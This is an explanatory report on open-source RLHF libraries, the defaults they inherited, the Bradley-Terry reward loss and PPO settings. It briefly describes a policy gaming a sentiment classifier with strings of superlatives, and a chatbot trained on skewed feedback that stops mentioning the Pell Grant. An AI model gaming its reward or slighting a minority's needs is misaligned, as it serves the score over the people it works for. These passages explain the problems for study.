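# Open-source RLHF libraries and the design defaults they encoded

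## What an RLHF library does and which choices it makes for the user

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of the models' answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI described its use of RLHF in the 2022 InstructGPT paper, and the release of ChatGPT later that year made many researchers want to try the method.

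An RLHF library is a package of code for training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researcher supplies a model, some data and perhaps a few settings. The library provides the training loop, the formulas, and a default value for any setting the researcher leaves alone. A researcher who keeps these defaults adopts someone else's choices, knowingly or not.

### The three-stage recipe

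*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic recipe in three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good answers written by people and train the model to predict them word by word. In the second, they make a reward model by removing the fine-tuned model's final layer, which turns its internal state into words, and training the rest to output a single score. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred, so that the preferred answer scores higher. The exact training rule is based on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

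*trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) repeated an OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts, using 129,772 posts for the supervised stage and 92,534 training examples for the reward model.

### One prompt through one training step

The early libraries ran the third stage with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO makes choices that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model.

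PPO training involves four models. An early demonstration of TRL, the oldest library discussed here, is small enough to show what each one does. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* documents the project, in which GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, receives the first few words of a film review and has to finish the review in a positive tone. Suppose the words are "I saw this film".

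The policy, which is the model in training, continues the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it has a complete review. The reward model then scores the review with a single number. In this demonstration, the reward model is a ready-made classifier trained on IMDB reviews to tell positive from negative. TRL's first showcase therefore ran the reinforcement learning stage without any new human feedback, such as comparisons between answers.

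The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. It computes the probability it would have assigned to each token that the policy wrote. Comparing these probabilities with the policy's own gives an estimate of the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trainer, the library component that runs the method from start to finish, multiplies this divergence by a coefficient β and subtracts the product, called the KL penalty, from the reward. For example, if the classifier gives the review 2.0, the divergence is 4 and β is 0.1, the policy receives a reward of 1.6. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why such restraints are used: a model that learns too much from one reward can get worse at everything the reward does not cover. Without a restraint, the policy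 might learn to write a string of superlatives because the classifier scores it higher than any readable review.

A score of 1.6 means little by itself, because some openings lead to a cheerful review more easily than others. At each token, the value model predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come, and the trainer compares these predictions with the reward the review earned. PPO then updates the policy to make tokens that did better than predicted more probable and the rest less so. The value model learns to predict a little better, and the cycle repeats with new prompts. In the film-review project, each cycle covers 256 reviews, and the whole run takes about two hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

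Large models make every part of this harder. Four models have to fit into memory and stay coordinated, and generating the answers took 80 percent of the training time when Hu and colleagues profiled a 7-billion-parameter model. To reduce the load, TRL made the value model an extra output layer on the policy, and trlX let the policy, value model and reference model share their frozen layers. A library may therefore decide even the number of separate networks for its user. Hu and colleagues argue that merging the value model with the policy, as TRL did, can lower performance and rules out the recommended practice of starting the value model from the reward model's weights.

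Two later methods drop some of the four models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It keeps the reference model but needs no separate reward model, value model or new answers during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, does generate answers during training. Instead of using a value model, it compares several of the policy's answers to the same prompt and credits each one according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

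Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) says of DPO, "Components that had looked fundamental suddenly looked optional." The learned reward model's role then partly returned in another form under GRPO, since a program can often check answers in mathematics or code.

### Five libraries, 2020 to 2024

Leandro von Werra created the repository for TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) on 27 March 2020, according to the index Ecosyste.ms; the project later moved to Hugging Face. TRL was meant to let people apply reinforcement learning to the language models in Hugging Face's library, and it offered PPO for doing so. In their description of *TRL*, von Werra, Belkada and colleagues (2020) write that the PPO code "largely follows" the structure of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 OpenAI paper by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues.

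trlX came from CarperAI, a research group with close ties to Stability AI and EleutherAI. It had reached version 0.5.0 by 22 February 2023, when CarperAI (2023) published that release. The library offered PPO and implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns from a fixed collection of scored texts and generates nothing new during training. The later paper adds A2C, an older relative of PPO. CarperAI wanted to train much larger models than TRL then could, and its project page thanks von Werra for the library that "initially inspired this repo".

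Havrilla and colleagues write that academic study of RLHF had so far lacked open-source training frameworks and datasets, and that they built several features "to increase the accessibility of RLHF to researchers". They sort those researchers by hardware. People with a single GPU get memory-saving techniques, people with one machine of several GPUs can train models of up to 20 billion parameters, and people with many machines can train models of up to 70 billion. The memory-saving techniques cut memory use by up to 75 percent for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, with little loss of reward.

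Microsoft's DeepSpeed team, which makes software for training very large models, released DeepSpeed-Chat in the same spring and advertised it in April as "Easy, Fast and Affordable RLHF Training" (DeepSpeed, 2023). The accompanying paper, *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023), says that the system "democratizes RLHF training". One script takes a pretrained model through all three InstructGPT stages, with PPO as the only method for the third. *DeepSpeed-Chat* puts the third stage for a 13-billion-parameter model at nine hours and $290 on a rented machine with eight GPUs. For a model a tenth of that size, all three stages take 2.2 hours on a single workstation GPU.

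Both papers thus treat accessibility as a matter of memory, hours, dollars and lines of code. They differ in how well they support the quality of the trained models. Human judges preferred Havrilla and colleagues' PPO models to the supervised versions in at least 60 percent of comparisons on a dialogue task, at every size from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues illustrate quality with a sample conversation and justify their recipe by its fidelity to InstructGPT. They aimed at "one-to-one correspondence" with InstructGPT's three steps and included two optional features that they say other projects often left out.

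The trlX paper promises easy access, but it also warns that reinforcement learning is "notoriously brittle to hyperparameter choice" (hyperparameters are the settings of the training process) and that finding good values often takes extensive searching. It reports that batch size, learning rate and reward scaling are especially important. The supplied values matter most to a newcomer with one GPU, who can do the training run that trlX makes possible but may not have enough compute for the search.

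The OpenRLHF paper followed in May 2024, from an independent team with co-authors from ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba. Hu and colleagues wanted to train models with more than 70 billion parameters, so they spread the four models across different GPUs, whereas TRL and DeepSpeed-Chat placed them on the same ones. The choice of training methods had grown by then. Besides PPO, OpenRLHF offered DPO; KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad; rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several answers for further fine-tuning; and conditional fine-tuning, which trains on answers labelled with their quality.

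ByteDance released verl in late 2024 for very large training runs, and Hugging Face's comparison of libraries lists it as tested on a model with 671 billion parameters. verl's early configuration page, *Config Explaination*, is organized around PPO and gives preset values for its main settings. According to later documentation, users can switch to GRPO or several other methods by changing one field.

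TRL's PPO code follows OpenAI's 2019 code, trlX was inspired by TRL, and DeepSpeed-Chat reproduces OpenAI's 2022 recipe. If all of these libraries contain the same value, it may have been chosen once and then copied, so it shouldn't be counted as several teams reaching the same conclusion.

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 frameworks, including all five of these. TRL originally offered only PPO. Hugging Face counts more than 75 methods in version 1.0, and its list of the main trainers with a stability guarantee does not include PPO.

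### How a library settles a question

A library makes a choice for its users when it offers only one option. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 0.1.1, PPO is the only training method. Users of that version could adjust how they ran PPO but could not choose another method within the library. Libraries now offer more methods, but they still limit the choice. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traced 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models, and looked for the methods in seven frameworks, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. Only 37 had reached even one framework, and only one had become an unconditional default. Pan adds that "inclusion is not use", so these figures describe which methods are available to users, not which ones they use.

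A hard-coded value is a number written into the code that users can't set through an option. RL4LMs, a 2022 library for mid-sized language models, has two in the controller that adjusts β during training. The controller raises β when the policy is further from the reference model than a target allows, and lowers it otherwise. Users can set the starting β and the target, but not how fast the controller reacts. The code caps the measured error at 20 percent in either direction and multiplies it by 0.1, so β can change by at most 2 percent per step and needs about 35 steps to double. To make the controller faster, users have to edit those two numbers in the source code.

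A library's default settings are easy to change, but they still matter because they reach everyone who builds on the library. In the instructions for CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the user imports a function named `default_ppo_config()`, enters a model name and a maximum text length, and starts training. Every other setting keeps its default value unless the user adds a line to change it. Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular training tools, run on the trainers in Hugging Face's TRL library, and Hugging Face recalls that "a shifted default" in TRL could become "someone else's incident".

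Users also inherit choices from the example scripts they copy. Hu and colleagues print a launch command for training a 70-billion-parameter model with OpenRLHF. It has five blanks, in braces, for the policy, the reward model, the prompt data, the name of the data column and the place to save the result. The command already sets the strength of the KL penalty to 0.01. A user can change that number, but the braces mark only the blanks as needing thought. If a script's value differs from the library's default, the script's value applies. Some copied values are easy to recognise later. The sample code in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* uses a learning rate of 1.41e-5 with GPT-2, and the same unusual number in a paper about a much larger model would point to TRL as its source.

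The least visible restriction is what the data format can hold. *RLSF* (2024) uses a separate reward for each token to tell a model which parts of an answer were wrong. According to the paper, TRL's PPO trainer "only allows for scalar reward signals", meaning one number for the whole answer, so *RLSF* rewrote that part of the library. Users could not have found this restriction in TRL's list of settings, because it was never a setting. RL4LMs' two hard-coded numbers were not settings either. A default at least has a name and a line in the documentation, so an attentive reader can see that there was something to decide.

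### When a setting becomes an unexamined assumption

Newcomers could not use a library that made them decide everything, so setting defaults is not a fault in itself. Some defaults come with a stated reason, which lets users judge whether they agree. Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service trains models for customers, leaves out the step in the original GRPO method that divides each answer's credit by the spread of scores in its group. In its documentation, the company writes "We intentionally omit this" and cites a later paper which found that the division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions.

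In this report, an unexamined assumption is a setting that a paper's conclusion depends on and that its authors adopted without stating a reason or testing an alternative. Most settings in most papers are harmless because the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Suppose a study copies a β of 0.01 from a script and finds that one reward model produces more helpful answers than another. Copying the value does no harm if the finding would hold at any reasonable β, but if the ranking reverses at 0.05, the study has attributed to the reward models a result that depends on the script's setting.

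Readers can often tell from a paper whether a setting was explained or other values were tried, but they can seldom tell whether the conclusion depends on the setting, because that takes a second experiment with the setting changed. In *RLSF*, the one-number reward hindered the research, so the researchers identified it and replaced it, and it was no longer an assumption for them. Other users of TRL kept the one-number reward because it never hindered their work, and their papers alone cannot show whether their results depended on it.

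## The reward trainer and the Bradley-Terry model

TRL's PPO trainer takes a single number for each answer, usually from a reward model, but the raters who supplied that model's training data only picked the better of two answers. TRL, DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF all use the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into scores.

### From a comparison to a loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, in a *Biometrika* paper on paired comparisons. Suppose every option has a positive strength u. The probability that A wins against B is then A's share of their combined strength:

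P(A beats B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

A neural network can output negative numbers, so a reward model's score r stands for the logarithm of the strength. Replacing u with exp(r) and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice, so each pair of answers adds this much to the loss:

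loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted preference is 73%, for a loss of 0.31. If the rater had picked the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31. A model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.69. As the gap widens, the loss falls at a rate equal to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and less than 0.01 once the gap reaches 5. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore have little influence on training, although a wider gap always lowers the loss a bit further. A statistician would call this logistic regression on score differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does.

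Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the assumptions about raters that the formula requires. Each answer must have a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. The difference between a rater's two biases must follow a logistic distribution. If it follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the older model that Louis Thurstone published in 1927. The choice between the two distributions is mostly a matter of fit and convenience. The assumption that each answer has one true value is much more demanding, and the counterexamples below challenge it.

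### What dropped out on the way to the libraries

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the Bradley-Terry model to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could prefer one, call them equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. A network assigned a reward to each moment, and the sum of the rewards over a clip was its score r.

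The researchers stored "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left out incomparable pairs. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This allowance matters most for careless labels. If a rater picks a clip that scores 10 points lower than the other, the loss would be 10 without the allowance, which caps it at 3.0, and the label has almost no effect on the scores.

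*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. Its published loss is the one derived above, with no case for ties and no allowance for random answers. On a subset of comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Many of the disagreements were presumably over close calls or matters of taste, but the loss treats every label as a win for one side.

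TRL's reward trainer uses the 2020 version of the loss, which appears in Hugging Face's newer documentation. The OpenRLHF paper also bases its reward model on Bradley-Terry. DeepSpeed-Chat computes the loss differently. According to *DeepSpeed-Chat RLHF 阶段代码解读(1)*, a Chinese-language walkthrough of the code, the network scores both answers at every token. The code finds the first token at which the answers differ, computes the loss at each position from there on, and takes the average. It keeps the score at the end of the answer only for reference at this stage. This amounts to assuming that a rater who preferred the finished answer also preferred each of its beginnings. A good answer with a slow opening would have to score higher than its rival from the first differing word. Anyone comparing reward models from DeepSpeed-Chat and TRL is therefore comparing two losses, a difference users could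 easily miss because both have the same name.

The libraries offer a few adjustments, including a margin. Hugging Face had added this option to TRL by version 0.7.4 and credits it to Meta's Llama 2 paper. The code of EasyDeL, a training library built on JAX, subtracts the margin from the score difference before applying the sigmoid. With scores of 2 and 1, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. The user has to supply a margin for each pair, for instance from ratings of how much better the chosen answer was.

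An April 2025 copy of *Reward Modeling*, Hugging Face's guide to TRL's reward trainer, describes the margin but no option for ties. It doesn't mention the Bradley-Terry model or give the main loss, so a newcomer could follow the guide and train a reward model without learning that the training relies on a modeling assumption. The newer documentation names the Bradley-Terry model and gives the formula.

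Some other tools include the Bradley-Terry name in their settings. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* shows a field for the type of reward model, with the value "bradley_terry". In *Reward Modelling*, the guide to a training tool that builds on TRL, "bradley_terry" is part of the name of a data format. The name gives users something to look up, but using it for a data format blurs the distinction between the data and the model. A list of pairs records what raters chose, and the same list can be used to train other models.

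### What a chosen/rejected pair leaves out

TRL's reward trainer takes a dataset with two columns, "chosen" and "rejected". A row has no place for "equally good" or "can't compare", and doesn't record who the rater was, which criterion they applied, or how many people looked at the pair.

Users can restore part of this by hand. They can enter a tie as two rows with opposite preferences, which has the same effect on the scores as the half votes of 2017, and they can record strength of preference in the margin column. They can also enter each vote in a split decision as a separate row. If five raters divide three to two, the loss over those five rows is lowest when the model gives the majority's choice a 60% probability, a score gap of 0.41. If the dataset's makers keep only the majority verdict, the data has one row, just as it would for a unanimous vote, and the loss keeps falling as the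 gap widens.

The rater's identity and the criterion are harder to restore. A user could add columns for them, but the standard loss doesn't use them, so the reward model would still have to give each response a single score for all raters and criteria.

TRL's trainer also removes long entries by default. In the April 2025 version, the limit is 1,024 tokens for the prompt and answer combined. This hardly matters for short chat replies, but in a dataset of long answers, the reward model isn't trained on the longest ones unless the user changes the setting.

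### Scores without a natural zero

If both scores in the worked example rise by 100, to 102 and 101, their difference is still 1, so the prediction is still 73% and the loss is still 0.31. Comparisons therefore can't distinguish the original scores from the raised ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the amount added can also differ from prompt to prompt, as long as both answers to a prompt receive the same amount. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better.

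In theory the shift does no harm, because adding a constant to every answer's reward doesn't change which policy is best. In practice it can cause trouble if, for example, a training script gives every unfinished answer a score of −1. That penalty is mild when normal scores are around 0 but severe when they are around 100.

Researchers have set the zero point of the reward scale in several ways. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread, noting that the rewards' position on the scale was "underdetermined by our learning problem". Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, so a positive score means a summary is better than the typical human one.

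TRL instead offers a centring term, which squares the sum of a pair's two scores, multiplies it by a coefficient and adds the result to the loss. With the recommended coefficient of 0.01, scores of 102 and 101 add 412 to the loss, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 add nothing. The term therefore pulls the average of each pair towards zero without penalising the difference between the scores. Hugging Face had added it by version 0.11.2, off by default. EasyDeL turns it on by default, with a coefficient of 0.1. Users who keep the default settings can therefore get differently centred scores depending on the library.

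Centring doesn't determine how far apart the scores are, which matters in the reinforcement learning stage. If one answer scores 2 with a KL penalty of 1.5 and another scores 1 with no penalty, the second is ahead after the penalty, by 1 to 0.5. Multiplying both scores by ten doesn't change the ranking of the raw scores, but it puts the first answer ahead after the penalty, by 18.5 to 10. The same β can therefore restrain the policy strongly with one reward model and weakly with another. For this sort of problem, a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Reward Model reward value range* recommends centring the scores during training, then dividing them by a constant tuned on held-out pairs, and finally normalising the rewards in the reinforcement learning stage.

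### A cycle and a minority with more at stake

Three raters, each with consistent preferences, can produce data that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent. Suppose one ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. No three scores can reproduce this, because if A scores above B and B scores above C, A must also score above C.

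At the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Each answer wins two thirds of the time against one rival and one third of the time against the other, which adds up to 1. Equal scores give the same total because they predict a half against each rival. The three fitted scores are therefore equal and every prediction is 50%, even though one answer in each pair won two thirds of the time.

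The Bradley-Terry model can also fail with only two answers, because it counts every comparison equally, however much the rater gains or loses. Suppose 51% of raters gain 1 from getting A instead of B, and the other 49% lose 10. On average, A leaves raters worse off by 4.39. But if each rater chooses the answer that suits them, A wins 51% of the comparisons and scores 0.04 above B.

This result depends on raters always picking whichever option is better for them. Suppose instead that they choose with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, using their personal gain or loss from A as the score difference. People who gain 1 would then pick A only 73% of the time, while people who lose 10 would almost always pick B. A would win 37% of the comparisons and score below B. The comparisons would reflect how much people care because those with more at stake would choose more consistently,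 a difference that is lost when everyone always picks the better option.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a realistic version of this case. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. The well-off customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the grant. The paper calls the customers' income "hidden context" because it affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's identity, a rater's mood and the labelling criterion are also hidden context.

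The paper proves that with such data, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the scores fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss put the answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins on average against the others. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both rivals by three votes to two, an average of 60%. B wins two votes out of five against A and all five against C, an average of 70%, and comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points to this weakness of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other. Without C in the data, A would win, so a reward model's highest-scoring answer can depend on which other answers were in the comparisons.

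The same work cites a caution from Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig about the analogy with elections. An election has a short list of candidates, but a language model can write an enormous number of answers, and the answers that raters see change during training.

The Borda order works well in many situations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it matches the order of average benefit when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because one topic matters enormously to one group. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, so a different loss would not have fixed the Pell Grant advice. The company would have needed to know who was answering, or how much the answer mattered to them. Average benefit is also not always the better target, since it gives most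 weight to the people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this potentially "quite dangerous".

The researchers then tested hidden context in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset that many newcomers have used. In one half, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other, the less harmful one. Combining the halves hides which criterion the raters used. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then had the models score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often its scores matched raters' choices about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

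| Training data | Type of reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Distribution, low end used | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the paper's own method, which predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. The range is wide where the criteria conflict. Predicting a range by itself led to a higher rate of harmful preferences than the standard model. The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that some raters would have hated. A second version of the method, which uses a bell curve for each answer, showed the same pattern with a smaller gain, from 30.5% to 20.3%.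 These figures are for reward models only, and the experiment did not train chatbots with them.

### Rival models and the case for keeping this one

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) criticizes how the Bradley-Terry model handles unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers one answer, the formula can only reach 100% with an infinite score gap. The best policy then gives the rejected answer zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is. Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer an answer and a dataset has three votes on it, the chance that all three agree is 52%. With a single vote, agreement is guaranteed.

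Part of the trouble is that the formula turns probabilities into log-odds, which rise steeply near 100%. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 98% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. The paper's alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), rewards the probability itself, which can't go above 1. The paper acknowledges that ordinary RLHF suffers less than the theory predicts, because in practice reward models don't fit the data perfectly and their score gaps stay finite. Its criticism applies mainly to DPO, which relies on the same assumption without a separate reward model. Its experiments use small artificial problems.

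IPO does not solve the grant problem either. It rewards an answer for its average chance of being preferred, which is again the Borda count, weighted by how often each rival appears. In the example with 51% and 49%, it would still favour A.

Other researchers question what the scores should measure. When Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards in a clip, they assumed that people judge a clip by what the agent collects in it. A clip can look good just because it starts in a good position. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead judge a clip by regret, meaning how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible. This model predicted human preferences better and led to better policies, but the paper left testing it with deep learning to future work.

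*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats an answer's quality as a probability distribution, much as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. It proves that Bradley-Terry is a special case of its more general model under particular assumptions about those distributions. The same formula also follows from other assumptions, such as the ones about raters' biases above, so using the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require accepting the assumptions in this paper.

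Sun and colleagues give the most thorough defence of using the Bradley-Terry model for reward modelling, though they also propose a replacement. They begin with a reason to doubt that the method should work at all. In Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, the model ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in one comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for every answer.

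A reward model avoids this problem by computing scores from a numerical representation of the text instead of estimating each one separately, so a comparison between two answers also affects the scores of similar answers. Sports statisticians do much the same when they rate a new team from its line-up before it has played. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons and a reasonably smooth true reward, the differences between the fitted scores approach the true differences. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, so it addresses the concern about sparse data but not the one about hidden context.

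They also argue that getting the order right may be enough. If the system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores in the correct order will pick the same answer. Precise probabilities are then unnecessary, which allows a simpler method that treats each answer separately, labels it as a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the score.

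In more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets, the classifier generally did better than Bradley-Terry, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The error rates ran from 5% to 38%, a range that the authors consider realistic for human raters. If disagreement like that among Stiennon and colleagues' labelers counts as error, real data would usually contain enough errors for the classifier to do better.

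This result may not apply directly to the libraries, for two reasons. The experiment trained a small network on fixed text representations, whereas TRL's reward trainer normally updates a language model. It also evaluated the reward models by picking the best of 500 answers, which depends only on how the answers are ranked. PPO weighs the reward against a KL penalty, so the size of the differences between rewards matters too. The classifier also doesn't solve the problem of hidden context, because it estimates the probability that an answer beats a random opponent, which again amounts to a Borda count.

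Raters nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt. People rarely state this convention, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require it. In these experiments, comparing answers to different prompts gave better reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were of similar quality. It would also determine the offsets between rewards for different prompts, which same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined. But the raters in these experiments were reward models, which can score any answer to any prompt. A person may find it much harder to decide whether a soup recipe is better than a summary of a court case.

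## PPO settings and their origin in OpenAI's 2019 code

PPO has to estimate how much each token contributed to an answer's single score and determine how far to change that token's probability. Early versions of TRL controlled both with a clip range of 0.2, a value coefficient of 0.1, a λ of 0.95, a γ of 1, four passes over each batch of answers and a learning rate of about 1.41e-5. Most of these values come from a 2019 OpenAI project in which GPT-2 wrote 24-token continuations of passages from books.

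### Sharing out the credit: γ and λ

The trainer attaches the reward model's score to the last token and a small KL deduction to every token. Write r(t) for the total reward on token t, and V(t) for the value model's prediction, just before token t, of the reward still to come. The trainer compares each prediction with what happened next:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

A positive δ means that the answer went better than predicted at that token. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and at 1 it has no effect. A token's advantage, which is the credit PPO assigns to it, adds its own δ to those of the tokens after it, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of γλ at each step:

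A(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

Researchers call this generalised advantage estimation. Suppose an answer has three tokens, the value model predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 at successive steps, and the answer earns 1.6 at the end, with no KL deductions. The three δs are then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. With λ at 0.95, the first token's advantage is 1.03. With λ at 1, it is 1.1, which is the reward of 1.6 minus the first prediction. With λ at 0, it is 0.3, and the final reward doesn't directly affect it. A lower λ therefore makes the estimate depend more on the value model.

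The effect of setting GAE's λ to 0.95 depends on the length of the answer. In a 24-token answer, the value model's prediction error at the last token still counts toward the first token's advantage with 31% of its weight. That weight falls to 7% in a 53-token answer and to practically zero in a 512-token answer, so the final reward can influence the first token's advantage only through the value model's estimates.

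### Limiting each update: the clip range

PPO compares the probability that the policy now gives to a token with the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. Call the ratio of new to old ρ and the clip range ε. For each token, PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest value inside it. Take a token that had a probability of 10%. With ε at 0.2 and a positive advantage, PPO gains nothing by raising the probability above 12%. With a negative advantage, it gains nothing by lowering it below 8%. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the probability of a good token has fallen to 5%, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and PPO still pushes the token back up.

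Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability past 12%, but updates driven by other tokens can still move it past that limit.

Clipping also does nothing until the policy has changed. The trainer generates a batch of answers, goes over it in one or more passes, and may split each pass into minibatches with an update after each. At the first update, every ratio is exactly 1 if the trainer has switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The quick-start command in TRL's current documentation uses one pass and one minibatch, so each batch gets only one update and the clip range has no effect. Anyone who compared clip ranges with that command would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that PPO is insensitive to the setting.

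### Training the value model: a second clip range and a coefficient

The value model learns from the same answers. Its target at each token is the old prediction plus the advantage, and its loss is half the squared distance from that target. OpenAI's code also clips the new prediction to within the value clip range of the old one. It computes the loss with and without this clipping and keeps the larger result. If the old prediction was 1.0, the target is 1.6 and the range is 0.2, moving the prediction past 1.2 doesn't lower the loss any further.

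Both clip ranges are 0.2 in TRL, but in different units. The policy's range is a proportion, so it means the same with any reward model. The value model's range is in units of reward, and training a reward model on comparisons doesn't fix the scale of those units. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rescaled their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so 0.2 was a fifth of a standard deviation. TRL's equivalent option, `use_score_scaling`, was off by default. If a reward model's scores are spread ten times as widely, the same 0.2 restrains the value model ten times as tightly.

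Finally, the trainer multiplies the value loss by the value coefficient and adds it to the policy loss. In TRL's early design, the value model was an extra output layer on the policy, so the coefficient determined how strongly errors in predicting reward affected the weights that also generated text. The coefficient matters much less when the policy and value model are separate networks, because Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels out any constant multiplier on the loss.

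### Which numbers match

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages of 32 to 64 tokens in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Judges preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons per style to the original 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Before involving people, the researchers tested the method with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews in place of human judgement. TRL's film-review demonstration, which uses an IMDB classifier, resembles that test more than the main experiment.

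Ziegler and colleagues used a γ of 1, four passes per batch with one minibatch each, 1,024 answers per batch for the style tasks, and a learning rate of 1.41e-5. For everything else they used "default values", meaning those of the PPO2 implementation in OpenAI's Baselines library. TRL's unusual learning rate therefore comes from OpenAI, and a later paper that uses it may have taken it from either TRL or OpenAI.

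The clip range of 0.2 also matches, according to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the OpenAI code. The 2019 paper gives no figures for λ or the value coefficient. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists them as 0.95 and 0.1. Apart from the learning rate, its setup closely follows the one Stiennon and colleagues used for Reddit summaries in 2020, in OpenAI's next project, so OpenAI is the likely source of both values.

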